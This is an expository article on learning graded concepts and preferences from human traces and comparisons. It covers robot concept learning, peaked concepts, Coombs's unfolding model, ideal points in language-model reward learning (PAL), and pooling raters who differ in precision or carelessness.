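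The simulated robot often failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The researchers attribute this to random sampling. Heat was a random number between 0 and 1 and almost never exactly 0, so the questions hardly ever covered a stove that was off. Their user study had eight heat levels and did not show this failure. Even with eight equally common levels, though, only one pair in 64 has the stove off in both states, so it would be better to choose such pairs deliberately.

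The study's 12 participants, aged 22 to 65, each answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and 100 about how heat should affect distance from a stove. Each set took about ten minutes. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of each concept and rated how well each matched their preference, on a combined scale from 4 to 28. The average was 12.3 for the unadjusted concept, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. So people can teach context this way, and 50 answers may be enough for a simple relationship. But the researchers had told participants which part of the context to think about, and had hidden an irrelevant laptop.

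The stove, the laptop and the person also stayed in the same positions in every state. This doesn't affect the original distances, which the researchers calculated by formula. But the adjustment comes from a network trained only with these positions, so its values could be poor when somebody moves the stove.

### A procedure for finding the right concept

These results suggest a sequence of four checks.

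One way to check which concept the traces have taught is to list the properties that could explain them. A property that rises along some traces and falls along others is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The list should include properties that change in the same direction along every trace, such as distance from a cup beside the laptop. It should also include properties that never change, such as the laptop's position or whether the cup is open, because the traces contain no evidence about their effect.

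The robot can help find gaps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses demonstrations of whole tasks, in which the properties a person attends to usually vary little from one demonstration to the next. If a property varies widely, the person may not care about it, or may have neglected it while concentrating on something else. In the paper's model, a property's influence on behaviour is its importance multiplied by the person's attention to it. The demonstrations determine only the product, so they can't show which factor is low. The robot therefore names the doubtful property and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and with a real arm, this recovered the person's reward better than random queries did.

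Asking the owner for her reasons may also shorten the list. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. (2026) found that adding stated reasons to preferences made learned rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate when conditions changed. But the owner may not think to mention every property that matters.

The check is to vary one property and hold the others fixed, which often means moving two things together. The table gives four comparisons for the mug, each starting with the hand above the laptop and a cup beside it.

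| Property to check | What to change | What stays the same | Answer if the concept is "over the laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the table | Move the hand and all the objects together | Their positions relative to one another | Equal |
| Posture | Swing the elbow | The hand and the objects | Equal |
| Distance from the cup | Move the cup away | The hand and the laptop | Equal |
| Distance from the laptop | Move the laptop away | The hand and the cup | Less than before |

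The check on posture is possible because an arm with seven joints can usually move its elbow while its hand stays still.

**The owner can collect equivalence labels where the concept should not change.** She should make a large change to the property she is testing, because "equal" may only mean that she couldn't see a difference. She should also repeat the check in another context, since a property that is irrelevant with an empty cup may matter with a full one. Checking every combination soon becomes laborious, because five properties need only five checks if she varies them one at a time, but there are ten pairs that might interact. It makes sense to start with the combinations where a mistake by the robot would do the most damage.

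**Rearranged scenes can test the concept.** The remaining explanations should predict different results in the test scenes, for example when the laptop is at one end of the table and the cup is at the other. The owner's comparisons are enough for this test because it checks only which states have more of the concept, not how much more.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) shows why one successful scene is not enough to check what a robot has learned. In this method, a person types corrections, and a language model adds a missing property, broadens one that is too narrow or removes one that is irrelevant. The experiments used sequences of five corrections, and the objects changed after each one. A correction could fix the robot's path in one scene but leave the robot with a wrong property that caused trouble in the next. The full method learned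 the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. Rival methods, including one that could only add properties, got worse as they accumulated irrelevant ones.

The language model judges relevance by common sense, and the researchers acknowledge that this fails for unusual preferences. One participant in the calibrated-features study wanted the robot to avoid the space above the stove even when the stove was off. A language model might well have treated distance from the stove as irrelevant in that case and removed it. Asking the participant to compare two positions near the cold stove would have revealed the preference.

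## Concepts with a best amount in the middle

As the mug moves across the table from left to right, "over the laptop" describes its position better until the mug is above the laptop, and then worse. Tea gets better as it gets stronger, up to a point, and then gets worse. How much trouble such a peak causes depends on where it occurs.

A peak in physical space causes no problem if every trace starts at the top and only goes down. A trace that crosses a peak or includes a temporary setback violates the assumption that earlier states have more of the concept. When people judge how much they like something instead of how much of the concept it has, each person's answers peak at that person's own ideal point.

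### Traces that start at the peak

The value of "over the laptop" rises and then falls along every horizontal direction, so no formula that gives each coordinate a fixed weight can represent it. A neural network can. The labels from a trace give only the order of states along one path. Bobu and colleagues' concept about two objects has two peaks, and their network learned its general shape.

The same approach works for concepts with a best amount in the middle. Suppose the owner wants the robot to hold out a cup at a convenient distance, which for her is 50 cm. She starts one trace there and moves the cup towards her face, then starts another at the same place and moves the cup away until it is out of reach. Convenience falls steadily along both traces.

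These two traces don't show how positions on one side compare with positions on the other. If each trace has four states between its ends, 70 different rankings of those eight states fit both traces. With evenly spaced ranks, the robot would give each set of four the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It would then treat 10 cm too close as equal to 10 cm too far if each were the second state recorded after the start. The owner can determine the full ranking with at most seven comparisons between the two sides.

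The default equivalence labels also add the assumption that a cup in her face is exactly as inconvenient as a cup out of reach. If she disagrees, she has to rate one of the ends.

### Traces that run over a peak

Suppose the owner sweeps the mug across the laptop from left to right, and the true values at five recorded positions are 0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The learning method labels the earlier state in each pair as having more of the concept. Of the ten pairs, four are labelled correctly, four are labelled incorrectly, and two are ties in which the earlier state is still labelled as having more. Evenly spaced ranks would give the values 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which puts the peak at the left end of the sweep.

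The training error does not reveal the problem, because a steadily falling function fits all ten labels. The labels conflict only when another trace passes through the same points in a different direction. If the owner sweeps back from right to left, every pair gets two opposite labels. The loss is then lowest when all five values are equal, at 0.69 per pair, which is the loss from giving each label a 50% probability. A pair whose loss stays near 0.69 after training is therefore a sign that traces contradict each other.

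A brief setback does much less damage than a peak. If the true values along a trace are 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, only one of the 15 labels is wrong, and a smooth network may fail to fit the bump. That is fine if the bump came from a wobble of the hand, but it is a problem if the robot should learn the bump.

One remedy is to split the trace where it turns. The sweep across the laptop becomes two traces that both start above the laptop, with the left half reversed. This leaves only correct labels but loses the comparisons between the two halves.

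Splitting can also introduce false ties. The trace with the setback becomes three pieces, running from 1 to 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.4 (after reversal) and from 0.6 to 0. By default, the method would label all three starts as equal and all three ends as equal, although only two of the starts and two of the ends are equal. The owner can prevent this by stating the end values as percentages. She could also leave out the equivalence labels at the cuts, because a shared state already connects neighbouring pieces there.

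### Robot progress that falls and recovers

Another remedy is to mark the reversal so that the labels on either side of it run in the right direction. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot's progress towards finishing a task, a graded concept that many robotics researchers now use. People who steer robots by remote control drop things, misalign them and try again, so progress can fall during a demonstration, but methods for learning progress usually assume that it rises throughout.

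Their method, called ReTVL, asks an annotator to mark only the moment when a correction starts. Annotators might disagree about when a mistake began or when the robot had fully recovered, but the start of a correction is usually easy to see. The method assumes that progress is lowest around the mark and creates four kinds of ordered pairs:

- A moment before the mark has more progress than a moment close to it.
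- A moment after the mark has more progress than a moment close to it.
- Of two moments before the mark, the earlier one has more.
- Of two moments after the mark, the later one has more.

Each pair has the logistic loss from the Bradley-Terry model. Pairs that reach further from the mark get less weight, because their order is less certain.

None of these pairs compares a moment before the mistake with a moment after the recovery. The network learns that relationship from the rest of the demonstration, where it learns to predict the fraction of total time elapsed, so a frame halfway through a successful run has a progress of 0.5. Elapsed time therefore determines the spacing, and the annotator supplies only the order near reversals.

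Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL with a real robot arm on four tasks: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and opening a drawer. For each task, they trained the network on 30 demonstrations and tested it on 20 others. They compared it with three methods that do not use the marks. TOPReward prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". Robometer is a general reward model trained on a large collection of robot data. RECAP-Value learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

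| Method | Rank correlation with time in clean runs | Share of cases with a higher value before the retry than at it | Share of cases with a higher value after the retry than at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

The third column is a better test than the last, because a function that always rises would score 0 in the third and 1 in the last. High scores in the last column are therefore weak evidence for any method. Robometer has the best rank correlation in clean runs but almost never registers a mistake, so a high overall correlation is little guarantee that a method detects reversals.

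Some of ReTVL's advantage comes from having the marks. To check how much the comparisons add, Qin and colleagues gave another version the same marks but trained it to predict progress numbers with dips written in by hand. It scored 0.486 in the third column, against 0.740 with comparisons. An annotator knows that progress fell but not by how much, and the comparisons don't require anyone to invent a figure.

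They then used the learned values to train robots from a larger set of imperfect demonstrations, giving more weight to stretches in which progress rose. The robots succeeded in 64 of 80 trials with ReTVL's values, 50 with RECAP-Value's and 33 when every stretch had the same weight. Stretches that people had labelled as bad got an average weight of 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with RECAP-Value. The overall difference between ReTVL and RECAP-Value is probably not due to chance, but the differences on single tasks could be, because each task had only 20 trials.

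The method assumes that every marked correction works. If the robot fumbles a second time, the progress labels still rise after the mark. Qin and colleagues say their pattern may not cover unsuccessful corrections and exploratory retries. A similar mark might work for traces, with the owner pressing a button whenever the mug starts to move back towards the laptop. However, Qin and colleagues tested only demonstrations of whole tasks.

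### Ranking by nearness to an ideal point

Marks and splits don't help when people judge liking, because different people's preferences peak in different places. In 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the *unfolding model*, which uses these differences by placing both items and people on one line. A person's position is their ideal point, and they rank the items by distance from it. Folding the line at that point would put the items in the person's order of preference. The researcher tries to recover the line from different people's folded orders.

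Suppose four teas, A, B, C and D, have strengths 0, 1, 3 and 7. A person prefers A to B if their ideal point is below 0.5, the midpoint between the two, and B to A if it is above. The six pairs have midpoints at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4 and 5, which divide the line into seven intervals.

| Ideal point | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | B, A, C, D |
| 1.5 to 2 | B, C, A, D |
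| 2 to 3.5 | C, B, A, D |
| 3.5 to 4 | C, B, D, A |
| 4 to 5 | C, D, B, A |
| Above 5 | D, C, B, A |

Only these seven of the 24 possible rankings can occur. In general, m items on a line allow m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings if no two midpoints coincide (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004, *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*).

Sixteen of the 17 missing rankings are impossible for any four items in the order A, B, C, D, whatever their spacing. For example, nobody can like B least, because either A or C is always farther from that person's ideal. The order alone allows 2^(m − 1) rankings of m items, or eight for four items. Seven of these occur here, and the spacing rules out the eighth, which is B, C, D, A.

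To see why, consider someone who ranks the teas C, B, A, D. They prefer C to B, so their ideal point is above the midpoint of B and C. They also prefer A to D, so their ideal point is below the midpoint of A and D. The midpoint of B and C must therefore be lower than that of A and D, so B + C < A + D. Rearranging gives B − A < D − C, so the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from C to D. If someone ranked the teas B, C, D, A instead, the gap from A to B would be the larger one.

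So a group's rankings contain information about spacing that an ordering by strength does not, even though nobody has judged a gap. But the information depends on who takes part. Only a person whose ideal point lies between 2 and 3.5 gives the ranking C, B, A, D. If everyone likes weak tea, all the rankings start with A or B, and they may not show which of the two gaps is larger.

One such comparison doesn't narrow the spacing much. With A at 0 and D at 7, it requires only that the strengths of B and C add up to less than 7, so 3 and 3.5 fit as well as the true 1 and 3. Adding items helps quickly, because every set of four gives a comparison between its two outer gaps. Five items give five comparisons and ten give 210. Three items give none, since their four possible rankings are the same for every spacing.

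Kamiya and colleagues note that a single attribute generally can't explain all the rankings in real data, so researchers add a model of errors or look for the line that fits the rankings best. They can also add dimensions, such as sweetness, but that weakens the test. With three dimensions, the model can produce all 24 possible rankings of four items, so it would fit any data about them.

When the rankings fit a line, a group can combine them without contradiction. Three people who rank three items 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Such a cycle can't happen under the unfolding model. For any odd number of people, the majority's ranking matches that of the person with the median ideal point.

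Predicting what one person likes also requires more than the order of the strengths. Someone with an ideal strength of 1.4 prefers A, at 0, to C, at 3, because A is 1.4 away from the ideal and C is 1.6 away. If a robot had learned the square roots of the strengths, A would be at 0, C at 1.73 and the ideal point at 1.18. C would then be closer to the ideal, so the robot would predict that the person prefers C. With only the right order, the robot can predict preferences between items on the same side of the ideal point, but not between items on opposite sides.

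### What rankings by many people can identify

Arias-Castro and colleagues proved in 2023 that error-free rankings determine the positions of both people and items, up to a similarity transformation, in the limit as the numbers of people and items grow. On a line, preferences alone can therefore yield an interval scale, as comparisons of distances do, though someone still has to specify whether A or D is the strongest tea.

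The result requires ideal points and items to fill some common stretch of the line. The people's positions are then determined, and so are the items' positions if the ideal points cover the items' whole range.

If the ideal points don't cover the range of the items, it may be impossible to tell from rankings how far apart some items are. Suppose all the ideal points lie between 0 and 1, while the items run from 0 to 5. Everybody is nearer to every item below 2 than to any item above 2, and everybody ranks the items above 2 in the same order. Those items could be moved twice as far away without changing any ranking. Similarly, a company that tests tea only on people who like it weak can't learn from their rankings how far apart the strong teas are.

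The paper's theorem has an alternative condition, that the items fill a convex region, which on a line means an interval. But the items in this example fill an interval, so the condition can't be sufficient on a line. The safer condition is that the ideal points cover the range.

The theorem assumes unlimited data with no mistakes or missing answers. Arias-Castro and colleagues know of no result on how fast the error shrinks as people and items are added, and they see no clear way to get one. Their theory also doesn't provide a method for computing the positions, which is known to be difficult in practice.

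Finding one person's ideal point is much easier when the items' positions are already known. Each answer then shows which side of the midpoint between two items the person is on. For example, someone who prefers B to C has an ideal strength below 2. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, studied how many answers this takes when the pairs are chosen at random. Locating a person in n dimensions to within a distance ε requires a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n/ε, so halving the error takes about twice as many.

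The spread of the items also matters. If they are bunched together, all the midpoints fall in nearly the same place. If they are too far apart, many midpoints fall outside the range of people's ideal points, and those comparisons add no information. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers saves many comparisons. On a line with items at every strength, each question can halve the interval where a person's ideal point could lie, which also halves the error.

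All of this assumes that a person has an ideal point. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, devised a test of this assumption. Respondents answer the same survey many times, each time under a constraint that forces them to lower their answer to one question in order to raise their answer to another. These trade-offs start from different corners of the space of possible answers, so they approach the ideal point from different directions.

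Seror's first theorem is too permissive to serve as a test. It requires only that some concave function with a highest point could explain the choices, and a constant function always can. The usable version also requires the function to rise towards the ideal point at each observed choice.

A sample of 469 French respondents answered two questions on policy priorities under 19 constraints. On average, a single ideal point could explain 82% of a person's choices. The region of possible ideal points covered less than 1% of the answer space for the median respondent. This is decent evidence that most of these people had something like an ideal answer, but the small regions overstate the precision a little because they are based only on each person's largest set of mutually consistent choices.

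### Agreeing and disagreeing with statements

Many surveys ask people how strongly they agree with a statement instead of asking them to rank several. People on either side of the statement can then disagree with it for opposite reasons. One statement in a survey on US immigration policy proposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they met requirements such as learning English and paying a significant fine. Some conservatives would disagree because they object to letting the immigrants stay, and some progressives would disagree because they object to the requirements.

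The *generalized graded unfolding model*, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin introduced in 2000, represents both reasons. Let d be the person's position minus the statement's position, and number the answers from 0 (strongest disagreement) to K (strongest agreement). The probability of answer k is proportional to

exp(α(kd − t_k)) + exp(α((2K + 1 − k)d − t_k)).

The first term is the weight for giving answer k "from below", when the statement goes too far for the person. The second is the weight for giving it "from above", when the statement doesn't go far enough. α determines how sharply the answers depend on position, and each t_k determines how common answer k is, with t₀ = 0. Dividing by the sum over all the answers turns the weights into probabilities.

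With only two answers, α = 1 and t₁ = −2, the probability of agreeing is

(e^(d + 2) + e^(2d + 2)) / (1 + e^(3d) + e^(d + 2) + e^(2d + 2)).

| Distance between person and statement | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.12 |

The curve is symmetric around the statement, but the reasons for disagreeing differ between the two sides. Someone 2 units above the statement has a probability of 0.47 of disagreeing from above and 0.001 of disagreeing from below. For someone exactly at the statement, both probabilities are 0.06.

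Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, objected that this model can't describe a statement that people at both extremes strongly agree with. Whatever the model's parameter values, the probability of the strongest disagreement approaches 1 at both ends of the scale. The model therefore suits the statement "There are more important issues to address than undocumented immigration", which committed people on both sides might reject, but not the claim that undocumented immigration is an important issue that must be addressed, which the same people would support. The two statements express the same division of opinion, but the model fits only one of them, so people's estimated positions depend on the question's wording.

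An analyst who expects this can reverse the coding of the answers beforehand. Lei and Rodriguez propose an *ordinal probit unfolding model* that doesn't require the analyst to anticipate it. Each statement has a row of points on the line, and people tend to pick the answer whose point is nearest to them, with normally distributed noise. Every answer except one has two points, one on each side. The points needn't be symmetric, so people on one side can object more mildly than people on the other.

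This alone doesn't meet their objection, because the basic version still sets in advance which extreme answer the two ends of the scale share. So they add a second component in which the answers run in the opposite direction, and estimate from the data which direction suits each statement.

Lei and Rodriguez compared the models on the immigration survey, which has ten statements and 2,621 respondents. On a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the new model scored 68,591, the older unfolding model 69,431, and a standard model in which agreement can only rise or only fall along the scale 77,064. For the statement about conditional legal status, the older model estimated equal opposition at both extremes. The new model estimated much milder opposition among progressives, which they find more plausible given the debate at the time.

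Most of the survey's statements were designed to provoke disagreement at both ends, which favours unfolding models in general. The comparison relevant to the objection is between the two unfolding models, and it is closer.

### Fitting a monotone model to peaked data

A *monotone model* assumes that more of a property always makes a given answer more likely, or always makes it less likely. To see how such a model fits a peak, suppose that one person's chance of accepting a cup of tea follows the bell curve e^(−(x − 4)²/2), where x is the tea's strength and 4 is the ideal. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2021) includes this simple ideal-point curve alongside the standard monotone ones. The table compares the bell curve with the best-fitting logistic curve for equal numbers of cups at strengths 1 to 5.

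| Strength | True chance of accepting | Monotone model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | +0.29 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.88 | −0.27 |

The monotone model correctly shows that this person tends to prefer stronger tea. But it ranks strength 5 as the best of the five, and at strength 6 it predicts that the person will accept the tea 95% of the time, when the true figure is 14%. A robot that maximised the model's output would brew the tea as strong as it could.

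The residuals, the true values minus the predictions, are negative at low strengths, positive in the middle and negative again at the top. Random errors would have no such pattern. If the ideal strength were 3, in the middle of the range, the best monotone curve would be flat at 0.50, and an analyst might conclude that strength doesn't matter to this person. The residuals would still be positive in the middle and negative at both ends.

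The error is harder to notice when the positions on the scale are also estimated, because a monotone model can hide the misfit by moving people along the scale. In the US House of Representatives, for example, the most extreme members of the majority sometimes vote with the opposition against their own party's bill because it doesn't go far enough. A monotone model can only treat these votes as evidence that the members are closer to the opposition, so it places them too near the centre.

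Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, gave each bill three positions instead of two: the bill itself, the existing policy, and a more extreme policy on the other side of the bill. A member nearest to either of the last two tends to vote no. This model fitted the votes better than a standard monotone model in all 18 Houses from 1987 to 2022, after allowing for its complexity. It also did better than the graded unfolding model in 14 of them. If the more extreme position is infinitely far away, the model becomes the monotone one, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which votes have a peak.

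In the immigration survey, the monotone model ranked respondents in an order that seemed unrelated to their stated party, while both unfolding models largely separated Democrats from Republicans. Yet the monotone model reproduced the share of people who gave each answer to each statement almost as well as the unfolding models did, so an analyst who checked only those shares would have missed how poor its ranking was.

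Checking the correlations between statements is a more demanding test, but it didn't single out the monotone model either. Of the 45 pairs of statements, 24 had an observed rank correlation within the 95% range that the monotone model predicted. The count was also 24 for the graded unfolding model, and 29 for the newer unfolding model. A correct model would be expected to have about 43 pairs within its range, so none of the three fully describes this survey.

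A similar error can arise when researchers pool comparisons from many people. Suppose people's ideal strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 7, and they compare the four teas A to D (at 0, 1, 3 and 7) without mistakes. The table compares the share of people who prefer each tea with the share the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts.

| Comparison | Share of people | Bradley-Terry model | Residual |
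|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 93% | 76% | +17 points |
| C over B | 71% | 62% | +9 points |
| C over A | 79% | 84% | −5 points |
| C over D | 71% | 76% | −4 points |
| B over D | 57% | 65% | −8 points |
| D over A | 50% | 62% | −12 points |

The fitted scale orders the teas by popularity, as C, B, D, A, and neither the order nor the spacing resembles their strengths. The share of people who prefer one tea to another depends on where the midpoint between the two teas falls among people's ideal points. A and D are as far apart in strength as two teas can be, but they tie because their midpoint is in the middle of the ideal points.

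The tie also allows a test that works for any link function. If A and D tie because they have equal latent values, any third tea should beat both equally often. But B beats A 93% of the time and D only 57%. Collecting more comparisons would not close this gap.

The pattern within each person's answers is equally useful for telling the two models apart. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise, so enough people should produce every possible ranking, whereas the ideal-point model allows only the seven in the earlier table. Researchers can check this only if they record who gave each answer.

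### Ideal points in language-model training

Developers of language models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a reward from comparisons pooled across many people. But people may want systematically different things from a model, such as short or detailed answers, so Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) applied the ideal-point model to this problem in *PAL*.

In PAL, a person's ideal point is a position in a many-dimensional space, and the person tends to prefer whichever of two responses is nearer to it. Distances in a language model's internal space may not match what people regard as similar, so PAL also trains a small network to transform that space until distances predict people's choices.

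Learning a separate ideal point for everyone would take too many answers per person. PAL instead learns a few *prototypes* that everyone shares and describes each person as a mixture of them, with weights that add up to 1. In one version, the prototypes are fixed points. The other version measures nearness by angle instead of distance and lets the prototypes depend on the prompt, since someone may want a brief answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. For a new person, PAL keeps the prototypes and the transformation fixed and estimates only the weights.

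This makes learning more efficient but limits whom the model can describe. A mixture always lies between the prototypes, so PAL can't place a person's ideal point beyond all of them. PAL also learns the space along with the ideal points, so its distances are the ones that best predict choices. The theorem on recovering a scale from rankings assumes that people judge by distance in a space of known dimension, so it gives no guarantee about the spacing PAL learns.

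PAL predicted choices very well when researchers had planted differences between people in the data. In one test, they took real preferences between computer-generated images, added colour filters to the images, and simulated two groups of users who preferred different filters. When the filters had the most influence, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a model with one reward for everybody. In another test, simulated users had interests such as art or mathematics, and accuracy approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as there were groups and enough answers from each user.

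On real comparisons of text summaries, using several prototypes made almost no difference.

| Number of prototypes | Accuracy for people in the training data | Accuracy for new people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 59.2% |

Chen and colleagues blame the way such data are collected. Companies and researchers give raters strict instructions about what counts as better, and the team that collected the summary data kept only raters who agreed with the team often enough. In a large collection of image comparisons, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. Ratings collected under such instructions measure how well people apply somebody else's standard, so they show few differences in taste.

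That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. An accuracy of 59% is only a little better than guessing, so PAL's small network may have missed much of what the raters had in common, let alone their differences. A better test would collect people's own preferences, without a rubric, and record who gave each answer. It would also need many answers per person, because in PAL's simulations adding prototypes made predictions worse when each person had given only a few.

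## Combining people who use the scale differently

People rank the same items differently partly because their ideal points differ. But even people who agree on the order of every item can differ in ways that distort a scale built from their combined answers. Suppose several housemates help the laptop's owner teach the robot.

| How they differ | Example | Data that can reveal it | Data that can't |
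|---|---|---|---|
| Where they start and stop a trace | One starts above the centre of the laptop, another at its edge | Stated start and end levels, or comparisons between traces | The order within each trace |
| How finely they discriminate | One rarely misjudges positions 2 cm apart, another often does | Repeated comparisons of close pairs, with a record of who answered | Flawless traces |
| Where they place category boundaries | Two see the same risk, but one calls it "high" and the other "moderate" | Everyone's ratings of the same items | Comparisons, which have no categories |
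| What they take the concept to be | One counts height above the laptop, another only horizontal distance | Comparisons of states that the two definitions order differently | Sweeps at a constant height |

### Pooling people who differ in precision

Suppose the owner and one housemate have the same latent values, and both follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the owner discriminates four times as sharply. A gap of 1 between two states then affects the owner's choices as much as a gap of 4 would affect the housemate's. The table shows how often each person picks the state with more of the concept, and the gap estimated by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to their pooled answers.

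| True gap | Housemate | Owner | Pooled | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.97% | 94.0% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 95.3% | Almost 100% | 97.6% | 3.72 |

The second gap is twice the first, but the pooled answers imply that it is only 1.54 times as large, and collecting more answers would not correct this. When gaps are very small, the inferred gap grows by 2.5 per unit, which is the average of the two people's precisions. When gaps are large, the owner makes almost no mistakes, so nearly all the errors are the housemate's and the inferred gap grows by only about 1 per unit.

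The pooled answers also contradict each other. If three states are spaced 1 apart, the two inferred steps add up to 3.57, but comparing the first state directly with the last gives 2.76. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of different ones. However, one person whose link function was the average of the two curves would produce the same win rates, so an analyst can't tell whether the contradiction comes from one person or a mixture without knowing who gave which answer.

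Pooling preserves the order of the states better than their spacing. Both people pick the right state more often than not, and larger gaps still have higher pooled win rates, as long as the same mix of people judges every pair. If the owner judged only the gap of 1 and the housemate only the gap of 2, the win rates would be 98% and 88%, and the smaller gap would look larger. Assigning pairs to people at random avoids this.

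### Tying traces that start at different levels

Pooling traces raises a different problem. Suppose the concept falls evenly from 1 above the centre of the laptop to 0 at a distance of 30 cm. The owner's trace covers the whole range, while the housemate's runs only from 15 cm to 30 cm. Both traces have the order right.

By default, FERL labels the two starting states as equal. The table shows the effect on five positions, assuming the robot enforces this equivalence exactly and a strong squared penalty determines the spacing, as in the earlier calculation for a single trace.

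| Distance from the centre | True value | Starts tied | Starts not tied | Housemate's start declared as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 cm | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 15 cm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 22.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the starts tied, the robot learns that 15 cm is as bad as the centre and worse than 7.5 cm. The false tie makes even the order wrong, though both people agreed on it. Dropping the tie helps only partly, because 15 cm still gets extra wins from the housemate's trace, which raise it to the same level as 7.5 cm.

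Declaring the start as 50% brings every value to within 0.05 of the truth, partly because the true values are evenly spaced. But the declaration is also a number on a scale, and one person may say 50% where another would say 70%.

### Giving each person a scale

The direct remedy for unequal precision is a *discrimination parameter* a for each person r:

P(r picks 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵣ(φ₁ − φ₂))).

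The data determine only the product of aᵣ and the gap, so the analyst sets one person's parameter to 1. In the pooling example, the housemate's log odds are 1 and 2, and the owner's are 4 and 8. Setting the housemate's parameter to 1 recovers the gaps of 1 and 2 and gives the owner a parameter of 4. This method requires some overlap in what the two people judge, and pairs close enough that each person gets some wrong. The owner misjudges a gap of 2 only about once in 3,000 comparisons.

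A parameter of 4 could mean that someone perceives the same gaps as a person with a parameter of 1 but with a quarter of the noise, or that they perceive gaps four times as large with the same noise. Both produce identical choices. The difference doesn't matter for a shared physical concept, but it matters a great deal when the numbers represent how much people want something.

*Anchors*, items that everyone judges, serve the same purpose for ratings. Suppose one person rates two anchors 2 and 8, and another rates them 4 and 7. If each person's ratings are a linear function of the same latent value, doubling the second person's ratings and subtracting 6 converts them to the first person's scale. One anchor would align only the zero points. A third can test linearity. If both people rate it 5, the conversion turns the second person's 5 into a 4 instead of matching the first person's 5, so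 at least one person's ratings are not linear in the latent value.

Anchors work only if people perceive them alike. That is a reasonable assumption for a mug 10 cm from a laptop, but it is harder to satisfy for a feeling such as happiness, because nobody can experience another person's happiness in order to rate it. Some surveys instead ask everyone to rate short descriptions of fictional people. This assumes that respondents understand the descriptions in the same way and rate themselves by the same standards they use for the fictional people.

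Without anchors, an analyst can subtract each person's average rating from their ratings and divide by the standard deviation of those ratings. If one person rates three items 2, 5 and 8 and another rates them 4, 5 and 6, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This is sensible when everyone has rated the same items, or random samples from the same collection. But if the second person had rated three items that were more alike, the calculation would make the small differences between them look as large as those between the first person's items. The calculation would also erase a real difference between someone who cares a lot and someone who hardly cares.

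### Careless judges and dissenting ones

A discrimination parameter suits people who err mainly on close pairs. A person who clicks at random to finish a paid task errs just as often on easy ones. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model this with a method called BBQ, which they first released in 2025. Each rater r has a quality qᵣ between 0 and 1. With probability qᵣ the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise tosses a coin:

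P(r picks 1 over 2) = qᵣ γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) + (1 − qᵣ)/2,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the items' strengths.

BBQ estimates strengths and qualities together by repeating two steps. First, it calculates the probability that each judgment was informed, which is qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2), where q is the rater's quality and p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the rater made. For a rater with a quality of 0.8, an expected choice with p = 0.9 is informed with probability 0.88, and an unexpected choice with p = 0.1 with probability 0.44. Then BBQ sets each rater's quality to roughly the average of these probabilities for that rater's judgments, and re-estimates the strengths with each judgment weighted by its probability of being informed. No round can make the fit worse, a guarantee that the older method Crowd-BT lacks. BBQ may still converge on a solution that isn't the best one.

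The researchers tested the methods by resampling the raters in each data set thousands of times and counting how often each method put the right item first. One data set covered 28 ways of compressing images. Some of its raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display.

| Raters | Bradley-Terry with priors | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
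| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

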